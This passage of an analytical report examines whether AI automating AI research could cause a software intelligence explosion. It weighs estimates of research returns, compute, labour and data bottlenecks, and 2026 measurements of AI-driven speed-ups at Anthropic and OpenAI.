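Suppose that over six years a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 8,000, while its software becomes 16 times as efficient. The number of researchers has doubled three times and efficiency four times, so r, the ratio of efficiency doublings to researcher doublings, is 4/3. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.7 times as much work as the last. If AI did the research on a fixed stock of chips, its workforce would double with each doubling of efficiency, so the next doubling would take 16 percent less time.

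Now suppose researchers also relied on rapidly growing computing power, and total research effort, including this computing power, rose 32-fold. Effort has then doubled five times, so r is 4/5. Each doubling takes about 2.4 times as much work as the last, and progress slows even if AI labour can substitute for all of that effort. The software is the same in both cases, so whether we predict an explosion or a slowdown depends on how we measure effort.

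### Estimates for different fields

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho developed methods for measuring r and applied them to computer chess and other fields. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's results for several kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill produced new estimates for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
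|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Chess engines | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Not given | Eth and Davidson |

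The ranges for language models and vision are 90 percent intervals, and the one for chess is a 95 percent interval. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's interval for reinforcement learning as 0.4 to 2.7. Language models are the only field in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. They are also the most relevant field, because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers.

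These estimates measure research effort mainly by counting people or their publications. For computer vision, Eth and Davidson counted researchers in the field, while Ho and Whitfill counted papers. Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Median efficiency grew 28 percent a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7 percent, which implies an r of about 4. They warn that this figure should be treated with particular caution.

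Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains that these studies miss. Better tools and later training could multiply r by up to two, and so could entirely new capabilities. They arrive at a range of 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 for a world where computing power stops growing. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range runs from a rapid slowdown to a strong explosion.

### Estimates from the leading companies

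Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort inside OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. Assuming software efficiency tripled each year, r is 1.3 if effort is measured by staff alone. Computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and when staff and computing are weighted by their shares, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to just under 1.

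Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and experimental computing power all triple each year, so their r is 1. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the fall in running costs, and divides the average by growth in staff. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The next table shows how much these results depend on the inputs. It combines each measure of efficiency with either the 2.4-fold annual staff growth that Tadepalli uses or Ho and Whitfill's 3.2-fold growth in staff and computing power together.

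| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | r, counting staff | r, counting staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent algorithms only | 1.09-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Running costs, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI's best guess for training | 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI's fall in price | 13-fold | 3.0 | 2.2 |

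The first and last rows are poor guides to r, for the reasons given above, but even the middle three differ by more than a factor of two. If research effort is unchanged, replacing threefold growth with tenfold growth only about doubles r, because r is a ratio of logarithmic growth rates. Epoch AI's essay suggests that r would rise several-fold.

In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an intelligence explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

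### How measurement errors affect r

Counting only researchers makes r too high if computing power for experiments has grown faster than staff, as it has at OpenAI. A second problem is that AI labour would grow during a software explosion but computing power would not, so only part of the research effort would increase. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power keeps its two-thirds weight, the value to compare with 1 is only a third of r. Their central estimate for language models would fall from 1.9 to 0.6. How large this correction should be depends on how well extra labour can replace experiments.

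Changes in researchers' talent could bias the estimate of r in either direction. If a growing field hires less able people, effective effort grows more slowly than headcount, so the estimate is too low. If high salaries draw in better researchers, the estimate is too high.

Ignoring outside research probably makes the company-based estimates too low, because companies use ideas from universities and other fields, where effort has grown more slowly. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow only about 23 percent a year. Dividing the 2012–2023 efficiency trend by that rate would raise r from 1.2 to almost 5, so the estimate depends heavily on who counts as contributing. The higher figure is surely too high, since it gives every researcher in the sector equal weight, and Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful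 at large scale.

Another error comes from combining data from different periods. Much of the efficiency data covers the decade before 2023, while the staffing data mostly begins with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the estimate of r is too low. The formula also assumes steady growth. When hiring suddenly speeds up, efficiency growth takes time to respond, so the formula temporarily underestimates r.

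Recent growth in AI labour has the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of their calculation because they assume it was still a small part of research spending. As its share grows, an estimate that counts only people and experiments will understate growth in effort and overstate r.

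Efficiency estimates have similar problems. If a study attributes gains from larger training runs to new ideas, its estimate of r will be too high for a world with fixed computing power. The estimate will also be too high if developers tune their models to benchmarks without improving them much at other work. Studies that omit gains from better tools and post-training underestimate r. After weighing the faster recent progress against its dependence on scale, Epoch AI considers a software explosion less likely than it did before, but still possible.

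### Whether past returns will last

Even a perfect measurement of r would only describe past returns, which will overstate future ones as easy gains run out. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. Cunningham and colleagues add that software that already uses half of a chip's potential can improve only twofold more. But a new approach can open up new opportunities, as reasoning models did in 2024, so r need not fall smoothly.

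Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of historical data. For example, a company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. This could help separate the contribution of ideas from that of computing power, although testing the results at full scale would be expensive.

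It would still not settle what happens over a long explosion. Ord's objection to inferring singular growth from a limited period applies here too. The language-model data from 2012 to 2023 cover about 16 doublings of efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden's limits for software leave room for another 20 to 53 after AI takes over the research. Suppose r is 1.2 when AI takes over and falls by 0.02 with each doubling. The same trend would have lowered r by only about 0.3 over the earlier 16 doublings, which could easily go unnoticed when the interval for language models runs from 1.1 to 3.2. But ten doublings after AI took over, r would reach 1 and progress would stop accelerating. Software would then be about a thousand times as efficient as when AI took over.

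## Whether research can speed up without more computing power or more people

AI research combines thinking with experiments, but estimates of returns to research treat research effort as a single quantity. Researchers need chips to train models and find out which ideas work. If a company had millions of AIs doing research but a fixed stock of chips, most of the AIs might have to wait for experimental results. An intelligence explosion would then need growing computing power, and whether that power grew linearly or exponentially would determine how fast AI improved.

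In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers the best objection to a software explosion to be that limited computing power for experiments would hold back progress. An optimist might answer that better-planned experiments would keep progress very fast on the same chips. The sceptic replies that each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last, so progress slows again once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as possible.

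### How scarce chips limit abundant labour

Economists often describe such limits with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. For AI research, it is:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research input, K is the computing power available for experiments and L is labour, both human and AI. The weight γ sets how much computing power matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and F approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) × K.

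Davidson's example uses equal weights (γ = 1/2) and ρ = −0.2, or a σ of about 0.83. If K and L both start at 1, F is also 1. With 1,000 times as much labour, L^ρ falls to 0.25. The average of 1 and 0.25 is about 0.63, and raising that to the power −5 gives a research input of about 10. With infinite labour, L^ρ is zero, the average is 1/2, and F is 2⁵, or 32, so adding AI researchers can never make research more than 32 times as fast on the same chips.

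The next table shows how the speed-up depends on σ, again with equal weights.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

A tenfold increase in labour has a fairly similar effect in every row, but a millionfold increase barely doubles the speed of research in the first row and raises it a thousandfold in the last.

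### What a ceiling means for growth

If σ is below 1, research input cannot grow faster than the computing power available for experiments for long, because the ceiling is proportional to K. Putting F in place of labour in the standard model gives dA/dt = δF^λ A^(1−β). Earlier, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 made software efficiency infinite after about nine years on a fixed stock of chips. If computing power is the bottleneck, the same values eventually give only quadratic growth on fixed chips. If computing power grows linearly, efficiency rises as t^3.2. Even if computing power grows exponentially, efficiency grows only exponentially, rising threefold a year when computing power grows 2.5-fold a year.

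Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips for every value of σ. If σ is above 1, returns to research (r) must exceed 1, as in the standard model. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − γ) must exceed 1, which explains why *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* cuts r by two thirds. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that software gets easier to improve as it gets better. A fixed staff of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

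A ceiling would still allow a large burst of progress. Suppose unlimited AI labour suddenly arrived and made research 32 times as fast, with β again at 0.5. Software that now improves threefold a year would become a thousand times as efficient in about 21 months, instead of more than six years at the present pace. By then, ideas would have become so much harder to find that the speed-up would be fully cancelled, and software would again be improving threefold a year.

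### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies divide their research budgets between people and chips. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing power. If companies respond by using four times as much computing power per employee, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5. The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest combination of people and chips that achieves a given amount of research.

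The data consist of 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. Figures for staff spending come from DeepMind's financial statements and OpenAI's early ones. For the remaining years and companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated pay from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

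Computing power for research was the hardest quantity to find. Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year and final training runs used 10 percent. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect the estimate of σ, but if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate could be badly distorted.

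The result depends almost entirely on how Whitfill and Wu measure the computing input. When they use raw computing power, σ is 2.58, so researchers can easily replace computing power. When they use the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading models, σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

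Both estimates come from the same spending pattern. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if it could replace labour. But leading training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages. Since companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, they probably could not replace these experiments with labour.

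The contrast remains when Whitfill and Wu look only at DeepMind, which has the best pay data (2.30 for raw computing power and −0.01 for frontier experiments). But the estimate for raw computing power falls to 0.89 when they adjust how they calculate its price. They call this result qualitatively similar, even though it is below the threshold of 1. The difference from 1 is too small to establish with their data. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap the speed-up at roughly 300-fold. A weakness of the estimate for frontier experiments is that the number of such experiments never changes in the data, because Whitfill and Wu fix the ratio of research to training computing.

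### Whether useful experiments must grow with leading models

Suppose a company has enough chips to run ten experiments a year at the scale of its leading model, and its software then becomes ten times as efficient. It can now run a hundred experiments a year on models as capable as the old one. But if it also uses the more efficient software to train a better leading model, each experiment at the new model's scale takes as much computing power as one did before, so the company can still run only ten a year.

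If experiments at the old level of capability remain useful, better software multiplies experiments as well as AI researchers. Doubling both inputs in the CES formula doubles research input whatever the value of σ, so an explosion on fixed chips again requires only that r exceed 1. If only frontier experiments are useful, the efficiency gains cancel out and the number of useful experiments stays fixed. The dispute is therefore more about what researchers can learn from models well behind the frontier than about σ.

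They might also learn from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is just as informative, the company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this raises the ceiling a thousandfold but does not remove it. To remove it, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments relative to the leading models.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Scaling laws already let researchers predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and further research could improve these predictions. But as the leading models grow, researchers may learn less about what works from experiments that use little computing power.

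Davidson argues that frontier experiments cannot be essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, leading training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so those chips could run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments. If algorithmic progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, at which extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years.

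### Whether other industries are a guide

Critics of the software explosion lack good data on AI research, so they have used estimates from other parts of the economy. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of σ for labour and physical capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to between 2-fold and 100-fold. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would stall before efficiency rose tenfold.

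Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research because most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would raise it by many factors of ten. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research input 1.40-fold if σ is 0.83 and 1.41-fold if σ is 1. No realistic study could detect that difference, yet adding labour alone can never raise research input more than 32-fold if σ is 0.83, while there is no such limit if σ is 1.

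Most of the estimates also describe the short run. Over longer periods, σ seems to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms invent production methods that suit whichever input has become plentiful. A factory might need decades for this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. The economic studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times as fast if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

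Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in their own right. Abundant AI labour could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and make every layer of the software more efficient. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Some improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, may need few large experiments, and researchers could focus on whichever route depended least on chips.

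On these grounds, Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, so computing power would limit an explosion mainly in its later stages. He very tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. His arguments give good reason to distrust the borrowed figures but do not provide a measured alternative. His view of how much AI labour could achieve with a fixed stock of chips rests on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers.

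Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. This would be cheap, but it would be hard to tell a σ of 0.83 from a σ of 1 using answers about a doubling. An experiment that gave some teams a hundred times as much AI labour as others, while giving every team the same chips for experiments, would reveal much more. Cunningham and colleagues also propose using AI labour in this way because it costs less than hiring people.

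### Tasks that only people can do

A shortage of people can hold research back, just as a shortage of chips can. Tadepalli's model applies the CES formula to the tasks that AI can do and those it must leave to people. In this model, human labor can become less important over time because AI takes over more of the tasks as it improves. Learning from ever smaller experiments would similarly reduce the need for chips.

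Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed H/s^(1/(1−σ)), where H is the number of human researchers and s is the share of tasks that only people can do. This limit rises as s shrinks, partly because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks.

In the long run, progress depends on the weaker of two forces: growth in the supply of AI labour and shrinkage of s. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises the supply of AI labour on fixed chips by η percent and reduces s by μ percent. With λ and β as in the standard model, an explosion requires both of these conditions:

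- λη > β
- λμ > (1 − σ)β

Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour and the ceiling set by human tasks must both more than double. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the ceiling doubles when s shrinks by about 24 percent.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast s is shrinking. He combines the horizon's growth with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, which implies that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 percent of the work still left to people. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. On that basis, he estimates that software alone shrinks s by about 69 percent a year, more than the roughly 29 percent that the condition for an explosion requires.

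Tadepalli's central estimate for this side of the loop is a return of 3.45, above the threshold of 1, although the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency, which governs the supply of AI labour, is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. If the model is right, the supply of AI labour is more likely to hold back an explosion than the tasks AI cannot do are.

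That conclusion depends on measuring difficulty by length. The model assumes that AI with a given time horizon can do every task up to that length and none that take longer. Some research tasks may be short but hard for other reasons, such as judging which of several odd results deserves another month of work. If AI never learned to do some of the tasks, the ceiling would stop rising. If people still had to do a tenth of the tasks, and extra work on the others could not compensate at all (σ = 0), the ceiling could be as low as ten times what people would achieve alone.

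Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so an explosion could stall for lack of chips even if both conditions held. The 49 percent of simulations that produce an explosion therefore exclude the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Tadepalli also counts AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as more efficient labour, which may understate the AI's value and therefore the chance of an explosion.

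### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even a company with plenty of chips and AI researchers would have to do some steps one after another. The standard model and others like it imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of making changes, testing them and learning from the results. Many calculations in an AI training run must also wait for earlier ones to finish.

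Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better technology, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise this limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as research inputs, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

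AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share records of every experiment. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model tend to share blind spots, so a million of them may produce far fewer different ideas than a million people would.

### Data as a further limit

AI systems also need data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Developers already rely partly on data that models generate, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI research suits this approach fairly well because agents can change a program, run it and see whether it improved. Feedback is slower and more expensive in biology and other fields that depend on the physical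 world.

The news site Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports two opposing views. Davidson expects automated researchers to find ways for AI to learn from much less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than the self-driving car company Waymo needed. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist yet. For example, running a huge computing cluster or managing dozens of research projects takes skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down.

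Reed imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Developers would need months of recordings before they could start training on them, and the first attempt would probably fail. Reed thinks such delays could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, already sees a similar constraint, because designing good tasks takes leading experts and there is a limited number to hire.

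A shortage of data could also confine an explosion to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, because it can check that work automatically, while its other abilities lag behind for lack of data. Software efficiency would accelerate, but growth in the wider economy might not.

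## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

In 2026, AI companies and outside reviewers began to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. In the closest look inside a single company, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

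### Two years of progress in one

The published part of METR's case relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have gained points on that index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks and is less precise. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

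METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

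Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret some of the data.

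The estimates also depend on the baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. But Epoch AI's period starts after the first reasoning models had raised the pace, while Anthropic's baseline includes some of the slower months before them.

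METR's result also depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models, which provide the evidence for a sustained acceleration. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

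People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 METR trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. They thought the tools had made them 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer when the tools were allowed. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about what current models can do, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

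### The work that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

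Anthropic built the index by extracting about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorting them into 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. A small shift in where Anthropic's own models draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads" could therefore change the headline figure a lot.

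Even an accurate figure would not measure how much faster research has become. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now take none, researchers could do 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). Claude also saves time on the tasks where it only collaborates, but the index does not measure how much.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the increase might imply for research, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. He finds that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried, though some of his colleagues disagree.

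The result depends on how much extra code increases research output. Eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research if output rises as the square root of the amount of code, and twice as much if it rises as the cube root. Kwa's assumption about the value of a line of code is also hard to defend now that AI writes most of the lines. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times its 2024 level. The baselines differ slightly, but nobody reports that research sped up anywhere near fivefold between the two quarters.

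### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete real research tasks without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, gives these estimates:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

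By October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they can complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least in this range. Part of the gain may have come from researchers learning to pick tasks that agents do well, rather than from real progress.

Success also varies by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

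Agents at OpenAI used to do half an eight-hour workday of work per researcher each calendar day, and now do 5.7 workdays. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. These figures measure inputs to research rather than its output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that computing power had also become more available.

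OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, which is more informative than asking how much faster they feel. The median answer was 40 percent of their team. If a team's output is proportional to its size, each remaining person would have to be about 1.7 times as productive for the team to break even. This estimate is still based on opinion, but it is much closer to METR's estimate than to the twelvefold gains in Anthropic's polls.

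People still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training said humans came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of those who worked on initial training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones.

### Two unpublished papers

A test in the summer of 2026 examined whether AI agents could do a whole research project alone. The researchers gave agents the questions behind two machine-learning papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents had six days to design and run experiments. The papers' authors then judged the results of both projects and rejected them.

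Eryk Salvaggio describes the test in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The agents could build the software for experiments but were poor at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle the question. They also made little use of feedback and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed.

Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Agents that satisfied the authors half the time would still fail twice in a row in a quarter of such tests, and agents with a 77 percent success rate would do so about one time in twenty. At least one result also points the other way. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. How the agents failed is more informative than the number of failures, because it matches OpenAI researchers' reports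 that the agents are poor at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

The test does not contradict METR's finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and AI can be very useful as an assistant even if it would fail working alone. The failures are evidence against a different claim, that the loop could already run without people.

### A doubled pace and a rising pace

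Ord calls a doubling of the pace a linear speed-up. If it lasted, time horizons would double every two months instead of every four, but growth would still be exponential. An explosion requires the improvements from a faster pace to keep raising the pace.

One year of data can't distinguish these possibilities. In the next table, the old pace is 1 and all three cases start at double that. In the second column, the pace stays doubled. In the third, it rises another 10 percent each time research makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. In the last, half of the remaining speed-up disappears each year, as might happen if AI had made a limited set of easy improvements available.

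| Year after the speed-up begins | Constant speed-up | Speed-up feeds on itself | Speed-up fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 29 | 1.0 |

In the second year, all three rates still fall within METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unless measurements become more precise, the first two cases would be hard to tell apart before the third year.

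Anthropic's document published with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR's figure is 1.9. These figures are weak evidence that the speed-up is rising, because all three fit within the same interval. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further, but it hasn't published enough detail to judge them.

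AI could realistically cause a temporary speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that occur when AI can improve only part of the process. For example, if two necessary stages of training use equal amounts of computing power, improving only one of them can at most double overall efficiency.

METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but companies also use far more computing power to run agents than they did a year ago. If progress sped up because of this extra computing power, it will keep speeding up only while the supply of chips for agents grows quickly. If it sped up because each agent became better, further acceleration depends less on new chips. Both changes happened at once, and no published figure separates their effects.

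### How large the productivity gain must be

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how strong the feedback must be for acceleration to sustain itself with no growth in human staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- returns to research (r);
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent;
- the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 percent.

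If the product is above 1, each pass through the loop brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Cunningham and colleagues express the result in points on the Epoch index, because percentages of a benchmark score have no clear meaning. Acceleration sustains itself if each point gained makes research and development at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared.

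With r equal to 1, the value their growth rates imply, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much work as the last. A threshold of 15 percent per point then implies that each doubling adds about five points to the index, because five gains of 15 percent double research productivity. This exactly offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes the same time. At 9 percent per point, five points raise productivity by only 54 percent, and each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before.

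On this calculation, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs, whereas Naam estimates that it is five to ten times too weak. But the result is sensitive to r. The threshold would be about 7 percent a point if r were 2, and 32 percent if r were 0.5. Today's 9 percent would exceed the threshold if r were above about 1.6. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.9, although it leaves out computing power for experiments. The 9 percent figure is at least as uncertain as r, since it comes from the kind of reported productivity gains that METR distrusts.

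In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their judgement is not independent of Cunningham's. The argument for "approaching" is that 9 percent is an average over the period since coding agents appeared, and the gain per point has recently been increasing. Nobody has published a separate estimate for the newest models.

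METR's later finding does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which is defined for fixed staff and chips. Anthropic was adding both, and a company doing so could double its pace even with a feedback loop well below the threshold.

### Patel's case for rapid acceleration

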